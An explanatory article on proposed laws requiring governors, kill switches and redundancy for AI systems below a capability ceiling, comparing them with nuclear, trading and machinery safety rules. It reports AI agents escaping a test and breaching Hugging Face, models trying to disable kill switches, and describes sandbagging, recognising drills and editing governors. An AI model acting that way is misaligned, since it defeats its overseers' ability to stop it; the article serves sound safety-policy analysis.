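# Mandatory Software Governors and Kill Switches for AI Systems Below a Legal Capability Limit

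## What is a rule that requires governors and kill switches below a capability limit?

A rule that requires governors and kill switches below a capability limit is a proposed type of law that bans building or deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a set level of capability. Systems below that level stay legal, but the more capable ones must carry software that restrains them while they run (a governor). Their operators must also keep a way to stop them that the system itself cannot reach (a kill switch), and each safeguard must have a backup. American legislators proposed parts of this design in separate bills in 2026, but no law in force anywhere appears to contain all of it.

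### Three bands

Suppose a statute divides AI systems into three bands. The ordinary band includes spam filters, meeting transcription programs and chatbots that answer questions about train times. Their makers have no duties beyond the general law. Systems that come close to the ceiling are in the restricted band, and their makers must fit safeguards. Systems above the ceiling are in the forbidden band.

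Two thresholds separate the bands. The lower one is a trigger threshold, above which a developer may continue but must meet extra legal duties. The upper one is a capability cutoff, which is illegal to cross. Nearly all the thresholds in today's AI statutes are trigger thresholds.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, which would closely resemble the bands, and the safeguards each level requires. It bases these levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it.

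### The safeguards, on one example

A company might have an AI agent run its servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The company's agent would monitor several hundred machines, restart those that fail, install updates, move work from busy machines to idle ones and rent more capacity when demand rises. To do this, it would hold passwords to nearly all the company's systems.

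A software governor limits what an AI system can do while it runs. Here it could be a program that sits between the agent and the servers and checks each command before passing it on. It might let the agent restart at most ten machines an hour and spend at most $1,000 a day on rented capacity, block access to the backup copies, and hold any command to delete data until a person approves it. These controls are common. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety methods for agents (2026), describes credentials that give access only to what a task needs, separate permissions for each tool, spending caps and human approval for irreversible actions. It also notes that stricter limits lower the risk of catastrophe but can block harmless actions that look unusual. For example, if a bad update takes down two hundred machines, the cap of ten restarts an hour would keep the agent from repairing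 them all that morning.

The word "governor" comes from mechanical engineering, where it means a device that measures a machine's speed and limits it. On James Watt's steam engines, weights on a spinning shaft swung outward as the engine sped up, which reduced the flow of steam. The comparison with AI is loose because the server agent has dozens of permissions to limit instead of one speed, and it could look for a way around its governor, which an engine never does.

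An external kill switch stops an AI system from outside, without depending on the system's cooperation. It takes away something the agent needs to run or to do harm, by cutting off the computers that run the model, cancelling the agent's passwords or closing its network connection. A typed "stop" command that tells the agent to shut itself down is not an external switch, because it relies on the agent to obey.

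In this example, the kill switch has to sit on separate equipment, behind passwords that the agent does not hold. The agent administers the company's servers, so it could delete a switch installed on one of them, or break it by accident during a routine update. Deliberate interference is more than a theoretical worry, since Semafor reported in July 2026 that AI models had already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the kill switch.

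Redundancy means having more than one safeguard for the same task. The company might arrange for the model's developer to cut the agent off at its end if the company's own switch fails, and ask its cloud provider to enforce a spending limit separate from the governor's. Bengio and colleagues use the term "defence-in-depth" for several layers of independent safeguards, where the others still work if one fails. Independence matters because a single fault can otherwise disable several safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the company has two kill switches that check the operator's identity through the same login service, an agent that takes the service offline disables both.

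### How to tell which band a system is in

A law that sorts systems into bands needs something to measure, and here a few technical terms come in.

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference. The developer can stop inference if the company rents its agent over the internet, because the model runs on the developer's computers, but not if the company has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own computers.

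Regulators often measure the size of a model by the arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold imposes legal duties above a set count, such as 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or above a set price for the computing. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would cover systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Compute thresholds are also used to define "frontier model", which ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That group changes with every release, so statutes need a number to define it.

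A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might check whether it can break into a simulated company network, or whether it gives a novice real help toward a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a legal trigger based on such results. The upper line of the three-band rule must be a capability threshold if it is to limit ability, since a FLOP count measures only the computation used to train a model. However, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability in a test.

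One reason to have a restricted band is that tests can miss an ability. A system that scores just under the cutoff may actually be over it, and the governor and kill switch protect against that mistake.

Another reason for such a rule, which gets less attention, is that a system's ability is not fixed when its training ends. The same weights can solve harder problems when given more computing power during inference or software that provides new tools. The server agent might therefore be under the capability limit with a modest amount of computing power and over it with a hundred times as much. In that case, a governor that caps the agent's computing power both restrains the agent and keeps it under the limit.

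### Four questions that the debate runs together

Asking whether AI should have a kill switch combines four separate questions: who must comply, what they must build, who may use it, and what the law bans outright. Legislatures can answer each question differently, as the 2026 bills do.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a business only if it meets three conditions. It must operate the technology or a system that incorporates it, make the technology available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company in the example uses its agent only on its own servers, so it would have no duty under the Act, however dangerous the agent was. The duty would fall on the developer that rents the model out.

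That developer would have to build a kill switch, but might not have to build a governor. The bill requires four abilities: to stop inference, to end users' access, to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and to shut the system down. A governor slows a system or disables one of its capabilities, and the bill puts these among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider when writing the detailed rules. *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, the sponsors' summary from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, instead includes the ability to throttle a system among the things that developers would have to maintain. Neither the required abilities nor the measures to consider include a second kill switch. The "backup system" mentioned in the bill is a substitute that keeps dependent work going once the AI has stopped.

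A rule that requires a company to have a kill switch doesn't settle who may use it, and the company could refuse to use it. California's recent proposals, which come from a state report that the Governor presented in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), deal with the two points separately. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio, in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), explained that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. A law could also give an official the power to order a stop without requiring anyone to build the means of obeying. That may be only a nuisance for a model on a single cluster of computers,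 but the order could be impossible to carry out for thousands of copies in customers' hands.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a developer build a system of any capability, provided the developer could switch it off. When Moran introduced the bill, he said, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would instead forbid superintelligent systems altogether. California's proposals include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That cap would limit a method of building AI, so it would not cover a very capable system that people had designed in the usual way.

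The three-band rule needs an answer to all four questions. Much of the disagreement over it is about whether people can reliably stop a very capable system. Those who are confident that they can see little use for the forbidden band. People who doubt it think the restricted band is useful only up to the point where the kill switch stops working, so they want the capability limit set below that point.

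### What people mean by "kill switch"

"Kill switch" is a headline phrase that covers very different duties. The Korea Times, in *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), defined it as the ability to halt an AI system that has malfunctioned or gone off the rails. That definition doesn't specify who halts the system or what exactly stops.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an Axios article, describes several kinds of kill switch and notes that no actual red button exists. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs, either for a single request or for an entire company's account. The Center for a New American Security,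 a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid license, so that a lapsed license would cut off the computing power.

These mechanisms differ widely in how well they fit the definition of an external kill switch. The license acts on hardware and needs nothing from the model. The credential block leaves the model running but removes its access, which would be enough for the server agent if the list of credentials were complete. The pausing procedure depends partly on the model's cooperation, because it relies on the model's written reasoning being an honest record of what it is doing. A company that announces a "kill switch" might mean any of them. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the phrase only in its title, and the body of the bill uses "shutdown capability" instead.

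### Whether any law has all the parts

No law in force as of December 2026 seems to require governors and kill switches for AI systems below a capability limit. The nearest American laws are those of California, New York and Illinois, which closely resemble one another. The Illinois act, described in WTOP News's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), applies to models with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large amounts of training compute. Developers must publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger, and submit to a yearly outside audit. Those duties belong to the restricted band, but they consist of planning and disclosure, and the act requires no governor or kill switch and sets no capability limit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute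 CSIS, found that the European Union's regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law, but that regime also sets no general limit on how capable a model may be.

California may act first on kill switches. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study in September, but the order itself did not require a shutoff, according to CBS News in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November are not binding. They need the legislature's approval, and for now the state has no such power to halt a model, according to UA.News in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7.

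California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown duty in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The idea returned in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, as it recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* that the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September. After the November elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin saw signs, though not clear ones, that kill switches might win supermajorities in Congress, as he discussed in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

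## Which laws already require governors, emergency stops and backup shutdown in other technologies?

Legislators who want a shutdown duty for AI can borrow from the rules for nuclear reactors, trading programs, factory machines and heavy trucks, which already require governors, emergency stops or backup shutdown equipment. The oldest of these rules date from the early 1970s. Their record is mixed. The trading rule had been in force for about a year when a broker lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its software.

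### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor makes heat from a chain reaction, which operators regulate by moving neutron-absorbing control rods into and out of the core. In an emergency, a protection system stops the reaction by rapidly inserting the rods, which is called a scram. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, engineers used to regard a scram as the final answer to any disturbance.

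The American requirements for this equipment are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1971. Applicants for a permit to build a nuclear power plant must submit design criteria for it, and the General Design Criteria set the minimum for water-cooled plants. The criteria have no size threshold.

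Criteria 20 to 29 cover the control and shutdown of the chain reaction. Criterion 20 requires a protection system that starts automatically when it senses an accident. Under Criterion 21, no single failure may disable that system, and engineers must be able to test each channel while the reactor runs. Criterion 23 requires the system to fail into a safe state if it loses power, is disconnected or catches fire. In many reactors, for example, electromagnets hold the control rods up, so a power cut drops the rods into the core.

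Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the ordinary control system, so that a fault in the equipment that runs the reactor does not disable the equipment that stops it. A kill switch on the server agent's own machines would not meet this requirement. Criterion 26 requires two independent means of controlling the reaction that work on different principles. One must use control rods, and in many plants the other is boron, a neutron absorber that operators add to the cooling water. Criterion 22 calls for different kinds of components where practical, since identical backups tend to fail for the same reason. The remaining criteria require enough margin to control the reaction even if some rods stick, limits on how fast a fault could speed up the reaction, and an extremely high probability that the equipment works when needed.

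The Code of Federal Regulations counts the failure of several components as a single failure if one event causes them all. By this definition, a company whose two kill switches depend on one login service would have no backup. The introduction to the criteria lists, among the matters still unfinished, how designers should guard against systematic faults that hit all the redundant parts at once.

Two plants then had such faults. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1980, an attempted scram left many of the control rods partly outside the core. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, the circuit breakers that should have released the rods did not open on the automatic signal, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand 30 seconds later. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) noted that Salem could have been worse. The reactor was at low power and the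 operators were already standing at the right control panel. If nobody acts after a failed scram, pressure can pass the safe limit in 47 to 100 seconds, depending on the manufacturer.

The NRC had already begun work on a rule about failed scrams, and it finished the rule in 1984. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* and applies to every commercial light-water plant until its owner permanently closes it. An anticipated transient is a disturbance that a plant should expect at least once in its life, such as a loss of outside power. The rule requires equipment for the case where such a disturbance occurs and the scram fails. This equipment must be of a different kind from the main trip system and independent of it from the sensor's output to the device that acts. Reactors made by Combustion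 Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox need a complete second scram system. Boiling-water reactors need another way to drive in the rods, a system that injects boron, and an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate the coolant.

Owners had to send the NRC design information to prove compliance. NRC staff evaluated it, and inspectors usually checked the installed equipment afterwards. A major reason for adopting the rule was uncertainty about how reliable the existing equipment was. Estimates from the 1970s ranged from about three failures in a million attempts to about one in ten thousand.

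The 2003 review judged that the rule had worked at a reasonable cost. Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years after 1997, and no protection system had failed completely since 1984. The extra equipment cost less than the NRC expected, mainly because it caused fewer false shutdowns. But some of the improvement came from reducing disturbances, which the NRC had recommended but not required, and failures are so rare that it would take many more years of operation to reduce the uncertainty about reliability. Boiling-water plants also still relied heavily on their operators, who in the worst case had about two minutes to start the boron system. When the NRC's staff wrote the rule, they thought nobody should count on human action in the first ten minutes. By that standard, OpenAI's procedure, which gives staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false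 alarm, would be a poor final safeguard against a fast-moving AI system.

The NRC is making its requirements more flexible. In March 2026 it approved a voluntary licensing route that relies more on estimates of risk and less on fixed requirements (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). A July proposal would also let applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria in their license applications, without requesting separate exemptions (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*). The NRC's chairman aimed to have the final version ready for the commission around the end of the year. One argument for the change is that many of the fixed limits reflect the technology that existed when they were set. Fixed numbers in an AI statute would probably become outdated much faster.

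### Trading programs

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides details such as an order's price, size or timing with little or no human involvement. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade this way to have "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses, and must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

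The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms may combine switches with procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders. They need not connect all their systems to one button.

The regulation also requires governors. Before a firm launches an algorithm, it must set limits on the number and value of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses. While the algorithm runs, other controls block orders that are too large or fall outside a set price range, and cap the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This last governor acts as a kill switch that needs a human decision only to restart the system.

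Every year, firms must check all this, test their systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, write a validation report, and get senior managers to approve it. During trading hours, both the trader and a risk team that does not report to the trader must watch the algorithms, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges provide a partial backup from outside the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the companion rule for trading venues, requires venues to set policies on their members' kill functionality and on suspending a member's access.

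These duties already apply to AI systems that trade on European markets. The regulation never mentions AI, but ESMA (2026) published guidance for supervisors in February that discusses it. According to *MiFID II*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, an AI trading system has to comply with the trading rules, and also with the EU AI Act if it meets that law's definition of an AI system. So the law already requires some AI systems to have a kill switch, but the requirement depends on what the system does, regardless of how capable it is.

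The American rule emphasizes limits on orders and does not expressly require a kill switch. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this market access rule in 2010, and it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) as Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or that give customers such access. They must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors or duplicates. The financial controls must stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

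### How Knight Capital failed to stop its own program

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong on August 1, 2012. Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges, still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to track when an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

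In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag, or software setting, that had once turned on Power Peg. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had traded. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

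Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The main monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

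Knight had no procedure for halting the router either. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the exchanges. They also removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. If someone had cut the connection in the first few minutes, Knight would probably have lost a small fraction of what it did.

The market access rule was already in force, so the case is also evidence of how much such a rule can do. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. It found that Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certification for 2012 was also defective. Enforcement since then has not solved the problem. FINRA's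 *Market Access Rule*, a collection of findings from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set limits too loosely, leave some order types out of their checks, or rely on vendors' controls they do not understand.

### Machines and trucks

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. Like the directive, it requires manufacturers to fit machines with one or more emergency stops, except on handheld machines and machines where a stop would not reduce the risk. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new dangers. The stop must hold until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Emergency stops must back up other protective measures and may not replace them.

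The regulation adds duties for machines whose control systems have "self-evolving behaviour", which covers systems that learn. The system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If a component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function, the manufacturer cannot certify it alone, and an independent body must assess it. Of the older rules, these duties come nearest to requiring a governor for AI. They suit a robot arm, whose task and reach an engineer can specify, better than a general-purpose agent, which has no movement space and which buyers value partly because nobody has to define its tasks in advance.

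Speed limiters on heavy vehicles are simpler, and they look more like the three-band rule because a number determines who needs a governor. Under EU law, trucks above 3.5 tonnes must have a device that limits them to 90 km/h, and vehicles with more than eight passenger seats must have one that limits them to 100 km/h. Approved workshops install the limiters, and inspectors check them at regular roadworthiness tests. The limiter controls only top speed, so it doesn't stop a truck from driving through a village at 80 km/h. A cap on an AI agent's computing power would have a similar weakness, since an agent with the right passwords can do a lot of damage with little computation.

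A rule with a measurable trigger may still not be adopted. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation proposed requiring speed limiters on vehicles above 26,000 pounds, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What makes these rules enforceable, and where AI differs

Regulators can enforce these rules because the law specifies a trigger that an inspector can measure, a safe state that the equipment must reach, periodic tests, and a named operator who is responsible for the result, all of which are harder to specify for AI.

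A truck's weight class is listed on its registration papers and doesn't change after a software update or during an inspection. A compute threshold is almost as easy to check, but training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, while a truck's weight directly affects the damage it does in a crash. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely but depends on tests that a model can deliberately fail. Trading law avoids this problem by regulating an activity, but European supervisors had interpreted the rules in different ways, and ESMA's 2026 guidance had to give examples of what counts as algorithmic trading.

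For most machines, the safe state is simply being stopped. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after an emergency shutdown, so the criteria also require cooling. Canceling a trading firm's orders does not undo its completed trades, and a kill switch would have left Knight holding whatever it had bought by then. European firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market. For an AI system that only answers questions, stopping inference is probably enough. The server agent is a harder case, because stopping it halfway through an update could leave a hundred machines unusable, and programs it had already started might keep running. Making it safe would require canceling its passwords and handing its work to people or to simpler software. A legislature might have to define the safe state separately for each kind of use.

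Criterion 23 also suggests that an AI agent should, by default, lose its access whenever the kill switch stops working or loses contact with the agent. The Center for a New American Security's proposal for licensed chips works this way.

Testing is informative in a reactor because a circuit breaker cannot recognize a drill. An AI model may recognize one, so it might accept a shutdown in a drill and still resist one later. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by testing the equipment outside the model, checking whether canceling the agent's passwords locks it out and how many minutes the staff need to stop inference. A governor is harder to test because the agent could find a way around it that the testers did not think of. The reactor criteria guard against worn parts, bad weather and human error, which do not involve a deliberate search for weak points. Frequent updates also make testing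 harder. European trading firms must test again after a substantial change, but according to Linklaters' summary of the 2026 guidance, many small changes to an AI model can add up to a large one that nobody has tested.

Under the older rules, there is always someone to hold responsible, such as the plant's licensee, the trading firm or the machine's manufacturer. With AI, one company may train the model, a second may host it and a third may give it passwords. The approach in the European Commission's trading regulation could also work for chains like this. A firm that lets clients trade through its connection remains responsible for their orders. It must pass those orders through its own controls, separate from any the clients have, and only the firm may change the limits. A firm that buys trading software also remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation.

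A similar AI law could require a developer to enforce limits on every customer who rents its model, in addition to the customer's own limits. The developer could not enforce those limits once a customer had downloaded the weights. A trading program can do little harm without access to a market, which a regulated firm controls, but no such firm controls access to a downloaded model. The law would have to treat whoever runs the model as the operator, and regulators would have to find that operator before they could enforce it.

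## How do governors and kill switches for AI work, and what does redundancy add?

A company can limit or stop an AI agent at five points: the software around the model, the passwords the agent uses, the service that runs the model, the servers and their power supply, and the chips themselves. Safeguards farther from the model are generally harder for it to tamper with, but they act more slowly and stop more unrelated work. A backup is most useful when it acts at a different point from the safeguard it backs up, and reliability engineers have a formula that shows how much this matters.

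### Limits in the software around the model

The governor in the server example checks each command before passing it on. The company that runs the agent usually controls the governor, although a developer can add limits that apply to every customer. The governor acts in a fraction of a second because each command has to wait for it. It is the only one of the five safeguards that can refuse one action and allow the next, so it is used most often day to day.

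A governor does not stop commands that bypass it, or harmful commands that its rules allow. For example, an agent allowed to restart ten machines an hour could restart the ten that matter most.

A governor is also vulnerable if it runs on the same system as the AI agent it restrains. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that ordinary access controls assume an accountable person started each program, so approving the person amounts to approving the program. This assumption fails for an agent, whose aims may differ from those of the honest employee who launched it. An agent also needs broad permissions to be useful, and those permissions may let it edit the governor's settings. The governor, like the kill switch, therefore belongs on separate equipment.

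### Revoking credentials

The next safeguard cancels the agent's access but leaves the model running. Whoever administers the company's logins controls it. According to Axios, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account.

How fast this works depends on how often other systems check that a login is still valid. A program that logs in typically receives a token, a digital pass that works for a limited time. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), by the security firm ERNW, explains that in Microsoft's login system, the service receiving the token checks its signature and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself, without asking the login system again. Deleting an agent's account therefore does not cancel the tokens the agent already holds. On Azure DevOps, a Microsoft platform for software teams, tokens generally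 last an hour, and Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* warns that the platform can take that long to react to a deleted account.

Microsoft's remedy is to have the login system notify other services when someone deletes an account or changes a password. The notice should arrive almost at once, but Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. The first version covered only Microsoft's email, chat and document-sharing services. The server agent would probably use a service principal, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post about extending instant cancellation to those accounts.

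Knight Capital's router ran up its losses in 45 minutes, three times as long as the fifteen-minute delay. A company could shorten the delay by giving its agent tokens that expire after a few minutes and must be renewed. But the agent would then also lose access whenever the login system went down.

Canceling passwords does not undo what the agent has already done with them. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, gives the example of an agent that has already established itself inside a network it attacked, and argues that a switch has to reach everything the agent can touch. For the server agent, that includes any accounts it created for itself, as well as the passwords the company gave it.

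### Stopping the model, the servers or the power

Stopping inference halts the agent itself. The developer can do this if it hosts the model, and so can the cloud company whose machines run it. Deciding to stop inference can take weeks, even if giving the command may take only seconds. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

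According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company afterwards set clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The company's 30-minute limit covers only the most severe alerts and starts when the system pages the responders. OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe problems. That would remove the human delay, but also the person who might notice a false alarm.

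Stopping inference prevents an agent from making new decisions, but a script it has already started, such as one that deletes old files, will keep running. Stopping inference at one company also doesn't affect copies of the weights elsewhere.

Turning off the servers also stops the scripts, if the operator knows which servers they run on. Axios noted that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single place to shut them off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed making cloud providers legally liable for rogue agents on their hardware, which would give them a reason to switch off the parts of their systems that such agents use. It acknowledged that this would work poorly against an agent that could manipulate the provider's monitoring. A provider can also switch off only its own equipment. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of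 AI Compute* (2026), notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others, and that providers' records do not cover computers that companies own themselves.

Cutting the power is the bluntest method. Data centers have backup batteries and generators, which an operator would also have to disconnect. It would also be hard to cut power to only the right machines. Ansari writes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Cutting power to the whole building would stop every other customer's work.

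### Chips that run only with a renewed license

Unlike the safeguards described so far, a license built into the chip does not require anyone to know where the system is running. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Center for a New American Security report focused mainly on enforcing export controls, described a security module on each data center AI chip that would block the chip if its license or firmware (built-in software) was out of date. The chipmaker or a regulator would renew the license periodically. The report noted that similar technology already keeps unauthorized apps off iPhones, but that commercial versions are not built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a quicker version, which chipmakers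 could deliver, possibly within a year, as a firmware update to existing chips with certain common security features.

A firmware check gives an attacker a single point to defeat. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, with every block checking for a license on its own. A block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever issues licenses. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number, so old licenses can't be reused. After verifying the signature, the block adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block authorizes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as routing data across the chip.

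Petrie's design is a dead-man's switch, which stops the machine unless someone repeatedly acts to keep it running. Petrie chose it because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

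Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, so that a broken connection does not idle the chips, but a regulator that refused a renewal might then wait days for the chips to stop. That is fast enough against stolen chips or a developer that defies an order, but too slow against an agent that is already deleting backups. Refusing a renewal would also halt everything else running on those chips.

The signing keys also become a target. An attacker could steal them and issue unlimited licenses, or destroy every copy and permanently disable the chips. Petrie's countermeasures include requiring several independent parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping encrypted copies of the keys in several places.

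Ansari compares this design with one that puts a single guard processor in a tamper-proof case, which would be easier to protect physically but would be a single point of failure. Both designs depend on on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations. As of April 2026, he classed it among the mechanisms without working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough use, so such chips would be unlikely to be common before 2032.

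Chips could also carry a governor. Ma and Forzani simulated Nvidia's A100 chip running the calculations of large language models, cutting its resources mid-run. Shrinking the chip's shared cache, a small and fast memory, to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by as much as 80% but had almost no effect on the writing of the answer. Making the cache respond more slowly did the opposite, slowing the writing by 80%. A hardware governor would thus need more than one control to slow both stages. In the simulations, the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of a second.

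The design gives software no access to these controls, so the agent would have no settings to edit. The slowdown would give investigators more time, or push the operator to switch to a smaller model. But an agent at a fifth of its normal speed can still use its passwords, and the design does not specify how to detect trouble. If the signal to slow down comes from outside the chip, an attacker could also try to block it.

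### How much a second switch adds

Engineers call the chance that a kill switch fails when somebody needs it its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. A switch that fails one time in 100 has a PFD of 1%. The PFD depends mostly on hidden faults. For example, somebody might remove a permission that the switch relies on, and nobody would notice until the next test or emergency.

Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate λ (lambda) and the switch is tested at intervals of T. The chance that the switch is broken is close to zero just after a test and rises steadily to about λT just before the next one, so the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is λT/2. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives this formula. A PFD of 1 in 100 therefore means that λT is 0.02.

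If a second switch can do the whole job when the first one fails, and staff test both on the same day, the chance that both are broken, averaged over the interval between tests, is (λT)²/3, which is 0.000133, or about 1 in 7,500. This is somewhat worse than the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying 1/100 by 1/100, because both switches are most likely to be broken late in the same interval. Testing one switch halfway between the tests of the other would bring the figure to about 1 in 12,000.

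All this assumes that the two switches break for unrelated reasons. The usual way to drop the assumption is to let β (beta) stand for the fraction of faults that disable both switches at once. The formula then has two parts:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

exida, a safety engineering firm, splits a redundant pair's probability of failure into two parts. The first covers separate faults in both switches. The second covers shared faults, for which the pair behaves like a single switch because a backup doesn't help. If 10% of faults are shared, the first part is 0.000108 and the second is 0.001, so the pair fails about one time in 900.

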